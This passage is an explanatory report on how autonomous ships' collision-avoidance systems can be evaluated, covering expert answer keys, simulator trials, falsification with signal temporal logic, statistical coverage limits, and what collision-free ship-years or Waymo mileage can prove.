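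The program then checks that the ships will pass safely, makes the required signals, and logs every rule it used, so an investigator can see why it acted. Verma and colleagues work through three encounters.

| Encounter | Conflict | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A cargo ship constrained by its draught is following a narrow channel. A ferry crosses from its starboard side. | The crossing rules tell the cargo ship to give way, but Rules 9 and 18 protect its passage. | The cargo ship holds its course and speed. The ferry turns to starboard and passes behind it. |
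| In open water, a tanker crosses from starboard and a fishing vessel converges from port. There is a shoal to starboard. | Own ship must keep clear of both vessels but has no room for the usual turn. | Own ship slows substantially, turns slightly to starboard and lets the tanker cross ahead. |
| Own ship is overtaking another in a narrow channel. A third ship approaches from starboard but is not yet on its final approach. | Own ship must keep clear of both. | Own ship gives up overtaking, slows substantially and stays on its own side of the channel. |

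The third answer uses the Supreme Court's ruling well, because the approaching ship is not yet on its final approach, so the crossing rules still apply.

The first answer is doubtful. Verma and colleagues cite the *Ever Smart* case to support giving priority to a ship constrained by its draught, but neither question before the court concerned draught. Verma and colleagues also specify that a risk of collision exists, so the answer conflicts with Rule 8 in the same way as the exception that Treloar and colleagues' program learned.

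The code for this encounter also contains a mistake. The line that records the constraint has a variable, X, where the cargo ship's name should be. The code follows the style of the programming language Prolog, in which that line would mean that every vessel, including the ferry, is constrained by its draught. Because people can read the key, they can easily find and correct the mistake.

In the second answer, own ship turns slightly towards the shoal, but the tree doesn't specify how far to turn or how much to slow down. A tester marking a policy against this answer would still have to decide what "substantially" means. Verma and colleagues claim that the tree reproduces expert decisions, but they don't describe any experts who judged the three encounters.

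### Asking experts

Experts can at least answer questions that no court has considered. In 2024, researchers in Norway published an experiment on how well people supervise autonomous ships, and they needed a set of correct answers to score the participants against. They chose eight difficult encounters from records of 1,010 ferry crossings of Storfjorden, a Norwegian fjord. For each encounter, they wrote a manoeuvre by hand, in some cases a dangerous or poor one, and presented it as the autonomous system's plan. Three experts then judged independently whether a supervisor would need to intervene. The researchers' method was to leave out any encounter on which the experts disagreed.

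Seven deck officers each went through all eight encounters in a bridge simulator, for a total of 56 runs. Each time, the officer arrived on the bridge, saw the plan on a chart, and had one to two minutes before the ship began to carry it out.

The officers often disagreed with the experts and with each other. The totals imply that four of the eight plans needed an intervention. One officer intervened in seven encounters, stopping all four bad plans but also three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice and must have let at least two bad plans through. How well the officers said they understood the plans had no clear connection with how often they were right.

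In one encounter, five of the seven officers intervened although the experts saw no need. Two of those interventions brought the ships dangerously close, and the officers responsible were still unaware of this when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. In the same encounter, a ferry that should have stood on gave way to a larger cruise ship, so the ships' actual manoeuvres would also have been a poor standard for good judgement.

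The expert key includes only encounters on which the experts agreed, so the experiment can't show how often experts agree. It also leaves out the disputed encounters, which probably demand the most judgement. The key has only two answers, too. Several officers who intervened "unnecessarily" explained that they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. They seem to have accepted the plan and objected only to its timing, but their interventions count as mistakes under the key.

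A better key would record the range of actions that each expert accepts. In an invented example based on the six-mile crossing, nine of ten captains accept a 60-degree turn made at once, six accept it after six minutes, and one accepts it after twelve. A policy that waits six minutes before making the turn would score 60%, and the tester could compare this with the average score of licensed officers in the same encounters. Disputed cases could stay in the test, because the scores would reflect how much the experts disagreed.

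The result would still depend on who was on the panel. For *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022), Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues at Kobe University in Japan surveyed 130 captains, officers and pilots from two shipping companies, a training agency and a pilots' association. Asked whether "ample time" in Rule 8 needs a number, 44% said yes and 56% said no. Those who wanted one suggested distances that included 6, 8 and 12 miles. In the six-mile crossing, own ship should turn at once under the 6-mile limit but is already very late under the 12-mile limit.

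The respondents were also split on whether an autonomous ship should be allowed to disregard the rules in a critical situation, with 53% in favour and 47% against. Opponents most often said that such ships can respond only to situations they have experienced before. Yet 74% of respondents thought that autonomous ships should have to show seamanship. Only 48% recognised that the COLREGs contain the principle of avoiding a collision regardless of the rules, even though Miyoshi and colleagues take it almost directly from Rule 2.

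Opinions also differed between Japanese and non-Japanese seafarers. When Miyoshi and colleagues asked whether autonomous ships would require changes to the rules on restricted visibility, 13% of the Japanese seafarers at one company said yes, compared with 69% of their non-Japanese colleagues. The groups are small (47 and 35 people), but a panel drawn from only one of them could produce a very different answer key.

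Choosing only officers who know the rules well would help, and there is reason to test their knowledge. *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) mentions a European project with about 1,500 participants, which found that the COLREGs are hard to understand and apply. But knowledge of the rules is easier to test than judgement, and choosing the officers with the best judgement would already require a way to recognise it.

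### Three ships in a simulator

Officers may agree more in practice than in surveys. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) compared ships steered by people with ships steered by algorithms in three encounters in the waters around Denmark and Sweden. Each encounter involved three ships, at least one of which had little room to turn. In the encounter off the Danish island of Anholt, one ship had to give way to a second, while a third had to give way to the first.

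Swedish navigators had already handled these encounters in a simulator for an earlier project. Weber and colleagues reran the encounters with algorithms steering all three ships. They used software from the marine technology company Wärtsilä and, in some runs, a second program from another developer. They also varied the settings. In the Wärtsilä software, for example, a ship might react 12 or 18 minutes before the closest point of approach, and its safety zone might extend about 0.4 miles or one mile ahead.

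The human-steered ships followed orderly tracks. Some combinations of settings produced similar tracks, but others produced erratic ones, even though the simulated sea was calm and the sensors were almost perfect. Weber and colleagues conclude that anyone testing autonomous ships should use human-steered ships as a benchmark and also run encounters that include both kinds of ship.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the tracks were compared by eye, not scored. Wärtsilä also intended its software to advise an officer, who could have changed a bad suggestion. And both programs appear to follow coded rules, so the result doesn't show how a learned policy would perform.

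The navigators produced orderly traffic even though the mariners in the Kobe survey could not agree on a distance. Weber and colleagues leave open whether the navigators shared an interpretation of the rules or adapted to one another. If they adapted, an answer key that lists the correct turn for each starting position would miss much of what they did well. The tester would instead have to score the whole encounter, with people steering the other ships.

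Orderly tracks can also be unsafe if ships routinely leave each other too little room. Common practice is a good guide to what other officers will expect, but that doesn't show whether it is safe.

### "Indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour"

One project claimed to have passed a test of this kind. Rolls-Royce led MAXCMAS ("machine executable collision regulations for marine autonomous systems"), which ran in Britain from 2015 to 2017. In Rolls-Royce's *MAXCMAS success suggests COLREGs remain relevant for autonomous ships* (2018), the project's leader, Eshan Rajabally, said that it had demonstrated collision avoidance "indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour", and that instructors at Warsash Maritime Academy had confirmed this by assessing the system exactly as they would assess a human.

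The instructors were well qualified, since training and assessing officers is their job. But the academy was a partner in the project, so they were not independent. *MAXCMAS Project* (Mediavilla Varas, Hirdaris and colleagues, 2017), written while the tests were still under way, describes how they worked. The team installed the system on one of Warsash's six simulated ship's bridges. The first series had 36 runs, each with one other ship. An instructor controlled that ship, which might follow the rules, turn the wrong way or travel at the wrong speed.

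The instructors judged whether the system recognised the risk, chose the right rule, acted early and substantially, kept a safe distance and returned to its planned track. A separate score used measurements such as the closest point of approach (CPA). A fault on one of these points counted as a failure of the system only if the system did not correct it in later runs.

After the first series, the developers changed the software so that it could recognise ships that were breaking the rules. It then met the criteria in the one-on-one encounters with such ships. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it makes the final pass less impressive, because the developers had already seen the system perform poorly in encounters of the same kind. A better retest would use different encounters.

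The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Ships Can Use COLREGs Effectively* reports the final claim without giving the number of runs that support it. Solent University, which Warsash is part of, also gives no counts for the harder achievements it lists, which include handling conflicting duties towards several vessels, operating in limited visibility and departing from the rules in an emergency.

"Indistinguishable" is also a stronger word than the method supports. The instructors graded the system, and a good grade doesn't show that they couldn't tell it from an officer. To test that, the researchers could have shown them pairs of recordings, one steered by an officer and one by the machine, and asked which was which. An instructor who was guessing would get 15 or more of 20 pairs right about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence of a visible difference. A lower score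 would be weak evidence that there was none, because an instructor who could spot the machine 70% of the time would still score below 15 in more than half of such tests.

The MAXCMAS software did not learn its behaviour from data. It searched for a good path each time, and it could choose different paths in the same situation. So even an exact repeat of an encounter it had passed might have turned out differently.

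### Could a machine take the officer's examination?

Governments already examine people before letting them take charge of a ship's navigation. The MAXCMAS team's approach suggests that they could give the machine the same examination.

Examiners of human officers don't have a complete answer key either. The international STCW convention sets standards for training and certifying seafarers, but critics say it doesn't describe all the skills needed for safe navigation in enough detail or explain how to assess them. Much therefore depends on the examiner, and the test can cover very few of the situations an officer may meet. Researchers who studied simulator examinations at Warsash designed just three collision-avoidance exercises to assess candidates.

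A few exercises can be enough to assess a person because the examiner already knows a lot about people. If a candidate handles a trawler sensibly in daylight, the examiner can assume that she would recognise a trawler of another colour and that she understands why a collision would be bad. Senior officers have also watched her deal with unplanned situations during months at sea. People who pass still make mistakes, but mostly familiar ones, such as falling asleep, getting distracted or misjudging a distance under pressure. The shipping industry has long experience with these failures and has developed watch systems, alarms and rest rules to limit them.

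An examiner who has seen a learned policy handle the trawler in daylight has no comparable experience for judging what else it can do. The Go program KataGo played better than any human but still lost to a strategy that amateurs can counter, so success at hard tasks does not guarantee success at easier ones. The policy might have relied on something that happened to be true in every exercise, such as the other ship broadcasting its position.

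An oral examination would be even weaker evidence of an autonomous ship's judgement. An officer's good explanation of Rule 19 is some evidence that she will slow down in fog, because the same mind produces the explanation and controls the ship's speed. On an autonomous ship, a language model could generate a perfect explanation of the rule while a separate program steered.

Comparing the machine with an ideal officer would be unfair, though. The seven officers in the Norwegian experiment were trained navigators, and some of them let dangerous plans through. Unlike a human candidate, a machine can take 10,000 exercises without getting tired, and examiners can repeat any of them with one detail changed. If nobody alters the policy afterwards, its skill won't fade as a person's can.

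But if the developers retrain the policy, it is in effect a new candidate. Ships that run the same policy also share its weaknesses, whereas each officer has different ones, so if the examiner misses a fault in the policy, every ship in the fleet will have it.

The officer's examination could still be useful as a minimum, since a machine that fails it should not steer a ship unsupervised. A pass would justify trusting the machine only in encounters similar to those it faced in the examination. To justify wider trust, examiners would have to set far more exercises than they give a human candidate and look for mistakes that no human would make.

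## Can simulated tests find the situations in which a learned system fails?

Simulation is the only way examiners can test a policy in thousands of encounters. Even then, they can run only a tiny fraction of the encounters a ship might meet, so the value of the test depends on how they choose which ones to run.

### Choosing the encounters

Experts can write the encounters by hand. Patil and colleagues tested their planner in four encounters adapted from the Imazu benchmark, a set of test cases for ships. In one, a vessel approaches head-on while another crosses from starboard. Encounters like these are easy to understand and repeat, and different teams can compare results on them. But developers know the encounters in advance and can tune a system until it passes, and the tests cover only situations that the experts thought of.

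Because traffic records contain few dangerous encounters, Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026), in *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, create new ones from ordinary voyages. They trained a neural network on a year of AIS data from the Singapore Strait to generate realistic tracks along particular routes. A program then pairs two tracks, shifts one in time so that both ships reach the same place at once, and keeps the pair if they come dangerously close in a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter. The tester can choose how close the ships come and how soon. The method still depends on good local AIS data, so a yacht without a transmitter will not appear in the tests.

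*Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from every encounter that could occur. In its example, a 75-metre cargo ship off Norway meets a sailing boat and a high-speed craft, neither of which has to carry AIS. Each encounter has eighteen parameters, including the position, speed and direction of every vessel and the strength of the wind, waves and current. A Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over the possible values, supplies up to 10,000 combinations. Fixed rules discard the harmless ones. For the rest, the program calculates several measures of risk, such as how much of the cargo ship's range of courses and speeds the other vessels block, and groups similar encounters. The tester runs only the riskiest encounter in each group.

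One of their formulas estimates how many groups to expect. With two ships and one point on the shore, own ship could be in danger of hitting one or more of the three, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 possibilities. Each of the two ships could be crossing, meeting head-on or overtaking, which gives 3² = 9 combinations. The estimate is therefore 7 × 9 = 63 groups.

This approach can produce encounters that nobody has recorded, and a tester can use the same ones for every system. But it assumes that a system which copes with the riskiest encounter in a group will also cope with the others. KataGo's defeats showed that this is doubtful for a learned policy. The filter also limits what the tests can show. *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method, which counted an encounter as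 hazardous only when the ships were within a mile of each other and within ten minutes of their closest point. The six-mile crossing would not count as hazardous until long after a good officer would have turned.

Falsification is an automated search for situations in which a system breaks a stated requirement. It uses the result of each test to choose the next one, so the search is tailored to the weaknesses of the system being tested. This requires a measure of how close the system came to failing, even when it passed.

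### Turning a rule into a score

Signal temporal logic provides such a measure. It is a form of temporal logic, the language in which Krasowski and Althoff wrote their rules, that also gives each statement a score, called its robustness. The score is positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false, and its size shows by how much. A few conventions are enough to score a whole rule:

- "Not" reverses the sign.
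- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over a period, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the higher of A's score with the sign reversed and B's score.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, by Müller, Finkeldei, Krasowski and colleagues, uses these conventions to score those rules. The crossing rule for a give-way vessel is the one given earlier, with slightly longer time limits. If an encounter lasts 60 seconds, own ship must have turned at least 20 degrees to starboard within 135 seconds of the encounter's start, and the ships must no longer be on a collision course at some point between 60 and 210 seconds.

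"On a collision course" means that the ships would pass within 1,800 metres if neither changed course or speed, and that they are closing fast enough to cover the distance between them within seven minutes.

Suppose own ship steers north at 7.5 metres per second (about 15 knots). Another ship approaches from the north-east, steering west at the same speed, and both are heading for the same point. They close at 10.6 metres per second, so the encounter begins 420 seconds before they would meet, when they are 10.6 × 420 ≈ 4,450 metres apart. After 90 seconds, when they are 3,500 metres apart, own ship turns 60 degrees to starboard. For simplicity, assume it turns instantly.

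The formula combines an angle with a speed, so Müller and colleagues convert both into seconds. They divide angles by the ship's maximum turn rate, 0.86 degrees per second, and speeds by its maximum acceleration, 0.12 metres per second squared.

- *The turn.* Own ship turned 40 degrees more than it had to, and 40 / 0.86 ≈ 47 seconds.
- *The collision course.* The ships would now pass 1,750 metres apart, which is 50 metres too close. To correct this, own ship would have to change its velocity by another 0.24 metres per second. The score is −0.24 / 0.12 = −2 seconds.
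- *The rule.* Both parts must hold, so the rule takes the lower score, −2. Own ship has broken the rule, but only just.

The table gives the scores, in seconds, for four possible manoeuvres at the same moment.

| Turn to starboard | Passing distance | Score for the turn | Score for leaving the collision course | Score for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | −23 | −13 | −23 |
| 30° | 910 m | 12 | −13 | −13 |
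| 60° | 1,750 m | 47 | −2 | −2 |
| 70° | 2,010 m | 58 | 20 | 20 |

A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish between the first three manoeuvres. The scores let a search program identify the 70-degree encounter as one that a small change might turn into a failure, so it can search for failures near there.

### Searching for failures

A system can pass a test of a rule that begins with "if" just because the situation the rule covers never arose. This weakness is called vacuous compliance. For example, the crossing rule counts as satisfied if the ships never get into a crossing encounter.

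Vacuous compliance would also mislead a search program, so Müller and colleagues use two separate scores. One measures how far a scenario is from bringing the rule into play. The other measures how well the policy obeyed the rule once it applied. Their program searches for failures during training, as follows:

1. It places two ships at random in positions likely to lead to a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter, and gives own ship a goal.
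2. It proposes a series of commands for the other ship and simulates up to 20 minutes, with the current policy steering own ship.
3. If no rule came into play, it adjusts the other ship's commands to bring one into play. If a rule did apply, it adjusts them to lower the policy's score.
4. It stops when the policy breaks a rule, or after 320 attempts, and adds the scenario to a pool of up to 1,024, from which the oldest drop out.
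5. The policy trains on scenarios from the pool, and the program searches again for failures of the updated policy.

The other ship has to obey the rules. When it is the stand-on vessel, it holds its course and speed, and in a head-on encounter it turns to starboard. Without this restriction, the program could make it ram own ship, which would reveal little about the policy. There are only two ships because a third can create conflicting duties.

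The restriction also rules out some realistic failures, because a system at sea will meet ships that break the rules. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) train a policy to steer several ships into the path of a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. They reward the policy for opportunities to intercept the vessel and penalise abrupt changes of course to keep the traffic plausible. They report that the policy worked in different encounters and against another version of the collision-avoidance system. A tester would need both kinds of search, because a system that fails only against reckless ships may still need improvement, even though failure against law-abiding ships is a clearer fault.

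### A compliance rate of 96%

Müller and colleagues compared ordinary policies, trained on random scenarios, with policies trained on failures found by three standard search methods. To make the comparison fair to the ordinary method, they tuned its settings over 90 training runs and used the same settings for the others. They trained each of the four kinds of policy ten times, each time with a different random seed, which is the starting point for the random choices in training.

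They then tested the policies on two sets of 10,000 scenarios, one random and the other drawn from the pools of found failures. The table gives averages over the ten seeds, with a range where the three search methods differed.

| | Random scenarios: ordinary policy | Random scenarios: trained on failures | Found failures: ordinary policy | Found failures: trained on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
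| Complied, including vacuous compliance | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| A rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Complied when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% | 26–31% | 26–31% |

The ordinary policy's 95.7% sounds impressive, but most of it is vacuous:

- Of 10,000 random scenarios, 21.0%, or 2,100, brought a rule into play.
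- The policy complied in 78.3% of those, or about 1,644, and broke a rule in the other 456.
- In the remaining 7,900 scenarios there was no rule to break, and all of them count as compliant.
- The overall rate is therefore (7,900 + 1,644) / 10,000 = 95.4%.

The published figure is slightly higher because it averages ten policies, each with its own rates. A policy that had encounters equally often but broke the rules every time they applied would still have scored 79%.

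The benefit of training on failures also barely shows in overall compliance, which differs by no more than one percentage point across the four kinds of policy on random scenarios. When a rule applied, the policies trained on failures broke it about half as often. But more of their voyages led to encounters where a rule applied, so the share of voyages with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%.

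Vacuous compliance can result from good early action. An officer who turns 60 degrees at the start of the six-mile crossing passes almost 3 miles from the other ship, so the formula never registers an encounter. She gets the same vacuous pass as a policy that happened to miss the other ship without responding to it. To tell these cases apart, a tester could rerun each voyage with own ship holding its original course. If an encounter then develops, the policy's early action probably prevented one in the original run.

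In many of the failures on random scenarios, the policy attempted no manoeuvre and headed for its goal at the risk of a collision. Müller and colleagues found that these runs clustered at scores around −20, close to the −23 in the first row of the worked example. The ordinary policies failed in this way more often than the others.

The results on found failures need care, because the scenarios came from the pools that the failure-trained policies had learned from, which gives those policies an advantage over the ordinary ones. Even so, the failure-trained policies broke the rules in more than a quarter of the encounters. The scenarios were also collected throughout training, so many exposed weaknesses of earlier versions that later training may have removed. A new search directed at the finished policies would be a harder test, as newly trained attackers were for the defended Go programs.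 The improvement on random scenarios is more convincing, because the ordinary policies had trained on scenarios of that kind and still did worse.

The policies trained on failures complied better with the rules but reached fewer goals. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since these policies make larger evasive manoeuvres. The 20-minute time limit may explain part of the drop. The goal is typically about 10 kilometres away, and a ship needs nearly 17 minutes to reach it at 10 metres per second, the top of the speed range that the reward favours. This leaves about three minutes for giving way. A real ship could usually arrive late, so a missed goal in this test may matter much less than a broken rule.

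### Estimating what happens between tests

Falsification finds individual failures but doesn't show how the system would behave in untested encounters. Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate this in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*. They tested a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel against requirements, written in signal temporal logic, to keep a safe distance, complete the mission and comply with the COLREGs.

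Their method fits a Gaussian process to the scores from the tests so far. This statistical model assumes that similar encounters tend to have similar scores. It estimates the score of every untested encounter and the uncertainty of that estimate, which is smaller the more the encounter resembles one already tested. The program next tests an encounter where the estimated score is low or the uncertainty is high. It continues until it finds a failure or has covered the whole range of encounters to a chosen level of confidence. Torben and colleagues report that the method took a feasible amount of time and found failures that would be hard to detect by hand or by trying every combination.

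That confidence depends on the model's assumption about how quickly scores change from one encounter to the next. In an invented example, a tester varies only the bearing from which the other ship approaches. The policy scores 20 seconds at both 40 and 50 degrees, and the tester wants to know its score at 45 degrees.

Suppose that, before any tests, the model expects scores to average zero with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and that the correlation between the scores at two bearings *d* degrees apart is

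exp(−*d*² / 2*ℓ*²)

The length *ℓ* determines how far a test result is informative about its neighbours.

| Assumed length *ℓ* | Estimated score at 45° | Standard deviation | Chance that the policy fails at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 22 | 3.5 | Less than one in a billion |
| 3° | 10 | 19 | 30% |

The same two passes can therefore justify either near certainty or serious doubt, depending on *ℓ*. A program can estimate *ℓ* from the test results, but this works badly if the scores change smoothly almost everywhere and drop sharply in one narrow gap between tests. The program will estimate a large *ℓ* and assign low uncertainty to its predictions in the gap, where it has run no tests.

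Such gaps are plausible for ships. A program that treats an encounter as head-on within 10 degrees of the bow may turn at a bearing of 9 degrees and hold its course at 11. Learned policies may have less predictable gaps, since nobody chose where their behaviour changes. The method of Torben and colleagues still improves on counting passes, because it shows where the tests are sparse. Its confidence level is conditional on the model's assumptions, including that the simulator is right.

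### When the search finds nothing

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They say that testers deem a system safe if a limited search finds no failure or if the estimated probability of one is low enough. The first standard is too generous, because a search may find nothing even if the system can fail, either because the failures are rare or because the search was poor. Sitorus and colleagues acknowledge that falsification does not prove a system correct.

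Even a large test can cover only a little of the range of possible encounters. Bolbot and colleagues calculated how far apart ten million Sobol points would be when 18 numbers describe each encounter. A regular grid with the same spacing would have about nine values for each number and 2 × 10¹⁷ points in all, 20 billion times as many as the sample. Running the whole grid at one simulation per second would take more than six billion years.

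Testers don't need to run the whole grid if failures occupy large regions of it, but some of those regions may be small. Suppose a policy fails only when each of five numbers falls within a particular tenth of its range. This happens in one encounter in 100,000, so 10,000 random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. A guided search could do much better if the score fell gradually towards the failure. But the score might stay high until the last moment, as KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning did, and so give the search no guidance.

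A report of a search that found no failures should therefore give the range of each quantity, the number of simulations and the number in which a rule applied. Testers can check the search by planting a known fault in a copy of the system, such as ignoring ships on one particular bearing. If the search misses the fault, its failure to find anything in the original is not reassuring.

No measure of coverage accounts for quantities that the tester left out. Bolbot and colleagues list visibility and water depth among the factors that affect navigation, but they omitted both from their example for brevity, so taking more samples would not have produced any scenarios with fog.

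Failures also differ in how much they matter. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, describe encounters as having a long tail, in which some will occur within months of operation and others perhaps once in a century. Testing has to cover enough of the rare encounters for the remaining risk to be acceptable. The researchers work for DNV, a Norwegian company that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. A falsification program looks for failures regardless of how often they would occur, so it doesn't show how far into the tail it has reached. Finding 100 failures that all need three ships to converge in a way that almost never happens could be less worrying than finding one in a common encounter.

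### Errors shared by training and testing

More tests will not reveal an error that the training and test simulators share. Müller and colleagues' simulator, like Krasowski and Althoff's, has no wind, current or sideways drift. The policy learns in that simulator and is tested only there. The search changes only where the ships start and what the other ship does.

In the worked example, a 70-degree turn after 90 seconds scored 20. If the real ship responded more slowly than the simulated one, so that in effect it turned 45 seconds later, it would pass about 1,730 metres from the other ship instead of 2,010, and the score would be −3. The policy would then fail at sea a test that it passes every time in the simulator.

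Tests can also share the gaps in the training data. If developers train a policy on AIS records from the Singapore Strait and testers generate encounters from the same records, neither the training nor the tests will include vessels without transmitters. Tests also cannot expose a mistake in a rule that is used for both training and scoring. Müller and colleagues penalise their policy during training using almost the same formula that they later use to score it. If a 20-degree turn is too small for the other ship's officer to notice, the policy could learn to make such turns and still receive full marks.

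Testers can reduce this risk by using a simulator that the developers did not build. Sitorus and colleagues use co-simulation, in which separate programs for the ship, its controls and the traffic exchange data at set times. Different organisations can supply these programs without revealing how they work, and a tester can replace one without rebuilding the rest. If a policy passes with one model of the ship and fails with another, at least one of the models is wrong or the policy has too little margin. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because different teams may make the same mistake, such as assuming that officers on other ships will respond promptly.

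### What human testers still have to check

*Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, a 2020 paper by Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues, presents a prototype that automates much of this work by generating encounters, running them and scoring the results for safety and compliance. Vasanthan and colleagues describe how the prototype uses those scores to choose new encounters in areas where the navigation system does badly. They argue that human testers still have to set up and monitor the process and examine both its results and individual cases.

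People can watch only a few of the simulated scenarios. Watching 10,000 scenarios of up to 20 minutes each at normal speed would take as much as 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. A random sample of 100 would probably contain few of the interesting ones. Testers would learn more by watching passes with scores just above zero, vacuous passes in which the ships came fairly close, and failures unlike the others.

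An experienced mariner can ask questions about each of these that the formula leaves out. A 70-degree turn may satisfy the rule but point the ship at a shoal. A manoeuvre with a high score may have confused the officer on the other ship. If the policy did what a good officer would have done, a failure may be the fault of the formula. Testers also have to judge whether the simulated traffic resembles the waters where the ship will sail, and whether the list of quantities omits something important. Vasanthan and colleagues suggest that testers add their own cases, based on past accidents and on weaknesses they have noticed in the system. They point out that this gives testers some of the responsibility that navigators used to have.

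Testers have to examine a policy again whenever it is updated, even after approval. Vasanthan and colleagues note that current rules require design changes to be considered but do not explicitly require new software tests. Rerunning the situations in which the old version failed is a sensible start. But if the developers trained the new version on those situations, testers will learn little about its other weaknesses from good results there and will have to search again.

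## How much do trials and trouble-free voyages prove?

A sea trial can reveal errors that don't appear in a simulator, because the hull, the weather and the officers on other ships are all real. But serious collisions are rare even among badly run ships. A system with a dangerous fault could sail for years without a serious collision, so a trouble-free voyage is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

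### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, and let *p* be its true chance of failing in each one. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of *p* at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

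When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 30% after 10 trials, where the exact limit is 26%, and 3% after 100 trials, where the exact limit is 2.95%.

A failure rate of 3/*n* means an average of three failures in every *n* trials. So after a trouble-free period of any length, the tester still can't rule out that the system averages three failures over a period that long.

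In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the American research organisation RAND Corporation, applied this kind of argument to self-driving cars. Their best-known figure, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports it, is that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the average on American roads at the time. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 is about 2.75 and the rate is per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. When they published, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016).

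Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that they had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their calculation allows no deaths, so the mileage alone does not settle the question about deaths.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,030. Chance could shift a count of 185 by roughly 15% either way, which is small compared with the difference. The main uncertainty is whether Waymo, which did the analysis itself, compared its cars with the right human drivers. Waymo calls these data retrospective validation and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready. It could not have used the mileage for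 that, because the cars had to be on the road to accumulate it.

### Counting in ship-years

Suppose conventional ships have one serious collision per 500 ship-years, where a ship-year is one ship in service for one year. This rate is only illustrative, since the real one depends on the type of ship, the waters and what counts as serious. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet is no worse, its operators need 3/*n* to be no more than 1/500, where *n* is the number of ship-years without a serious collision. They therefore need at least 1,500 ship-years without one.

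If the fleet has one collision, it needs more time. Let *μ* be the average number of collisions that a fleet of this kind would have over the whole period. The chance of seeing no more than one is

e^(−*μ*) × (1 + *μ*)

This falls to 5% when *μ* is 4.74, and 4.74 × 500 is about 2,400 ship-years. The table extends the calculation.

| Collisions seen | Upper limit on the average number | Ship-years needed |
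|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 3,900 |

The shortest of these tests requires 1,500 ship-years without a collision. A hundred ships would take 15 years to complete it, and safe ships could easily fail. An autonomous fleet as safe as conventional ships would have only a 5% chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

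These calculations leave out everything engineers know about a ship before it sails. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, a researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues says it is more realistic to ask how far driving raises the confidence engineers already had. The researcher points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. Strong claims are still hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

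How much a collision-free record proves depends heavily on how confident the engineers were beforehand. Suppose a new ship design is either good, with one collision per 5,000 ship-years, or bad, with one per 50. A good fleet has a 98% chance of completing 100 ship-years without a collision, and a bad one has a 14% chance. If the engineers were 90% sure beforehand that the design was good, 100 collision-free ship-years should make them 98.5% sure. If they were only 50% sure, the same record should make them 88% sure, which leaves eight times as much doubt. If their initial confidence came from a simulator that left out something important, that error carries over into the result.

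### Suzaku's 107 avoidances

Japan has published more figures about its trials than most countries. The Nippon Foundation, a charitable foundation, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to develop autonomous coastal ships. The foundation's *5th Demonstration Test of Fully Autonomous Ship Navigation Successfully Completed* (2022) describes a 790-kilometre round trip between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay by the *Suzaku*, a 95-metre container ship. About 500 ships pass through Tokyo Bay each day. NYK (2022), the shipping group whose companies led the trial, says a centre on shore monitored the ship and could steer it remotely in an emergency.

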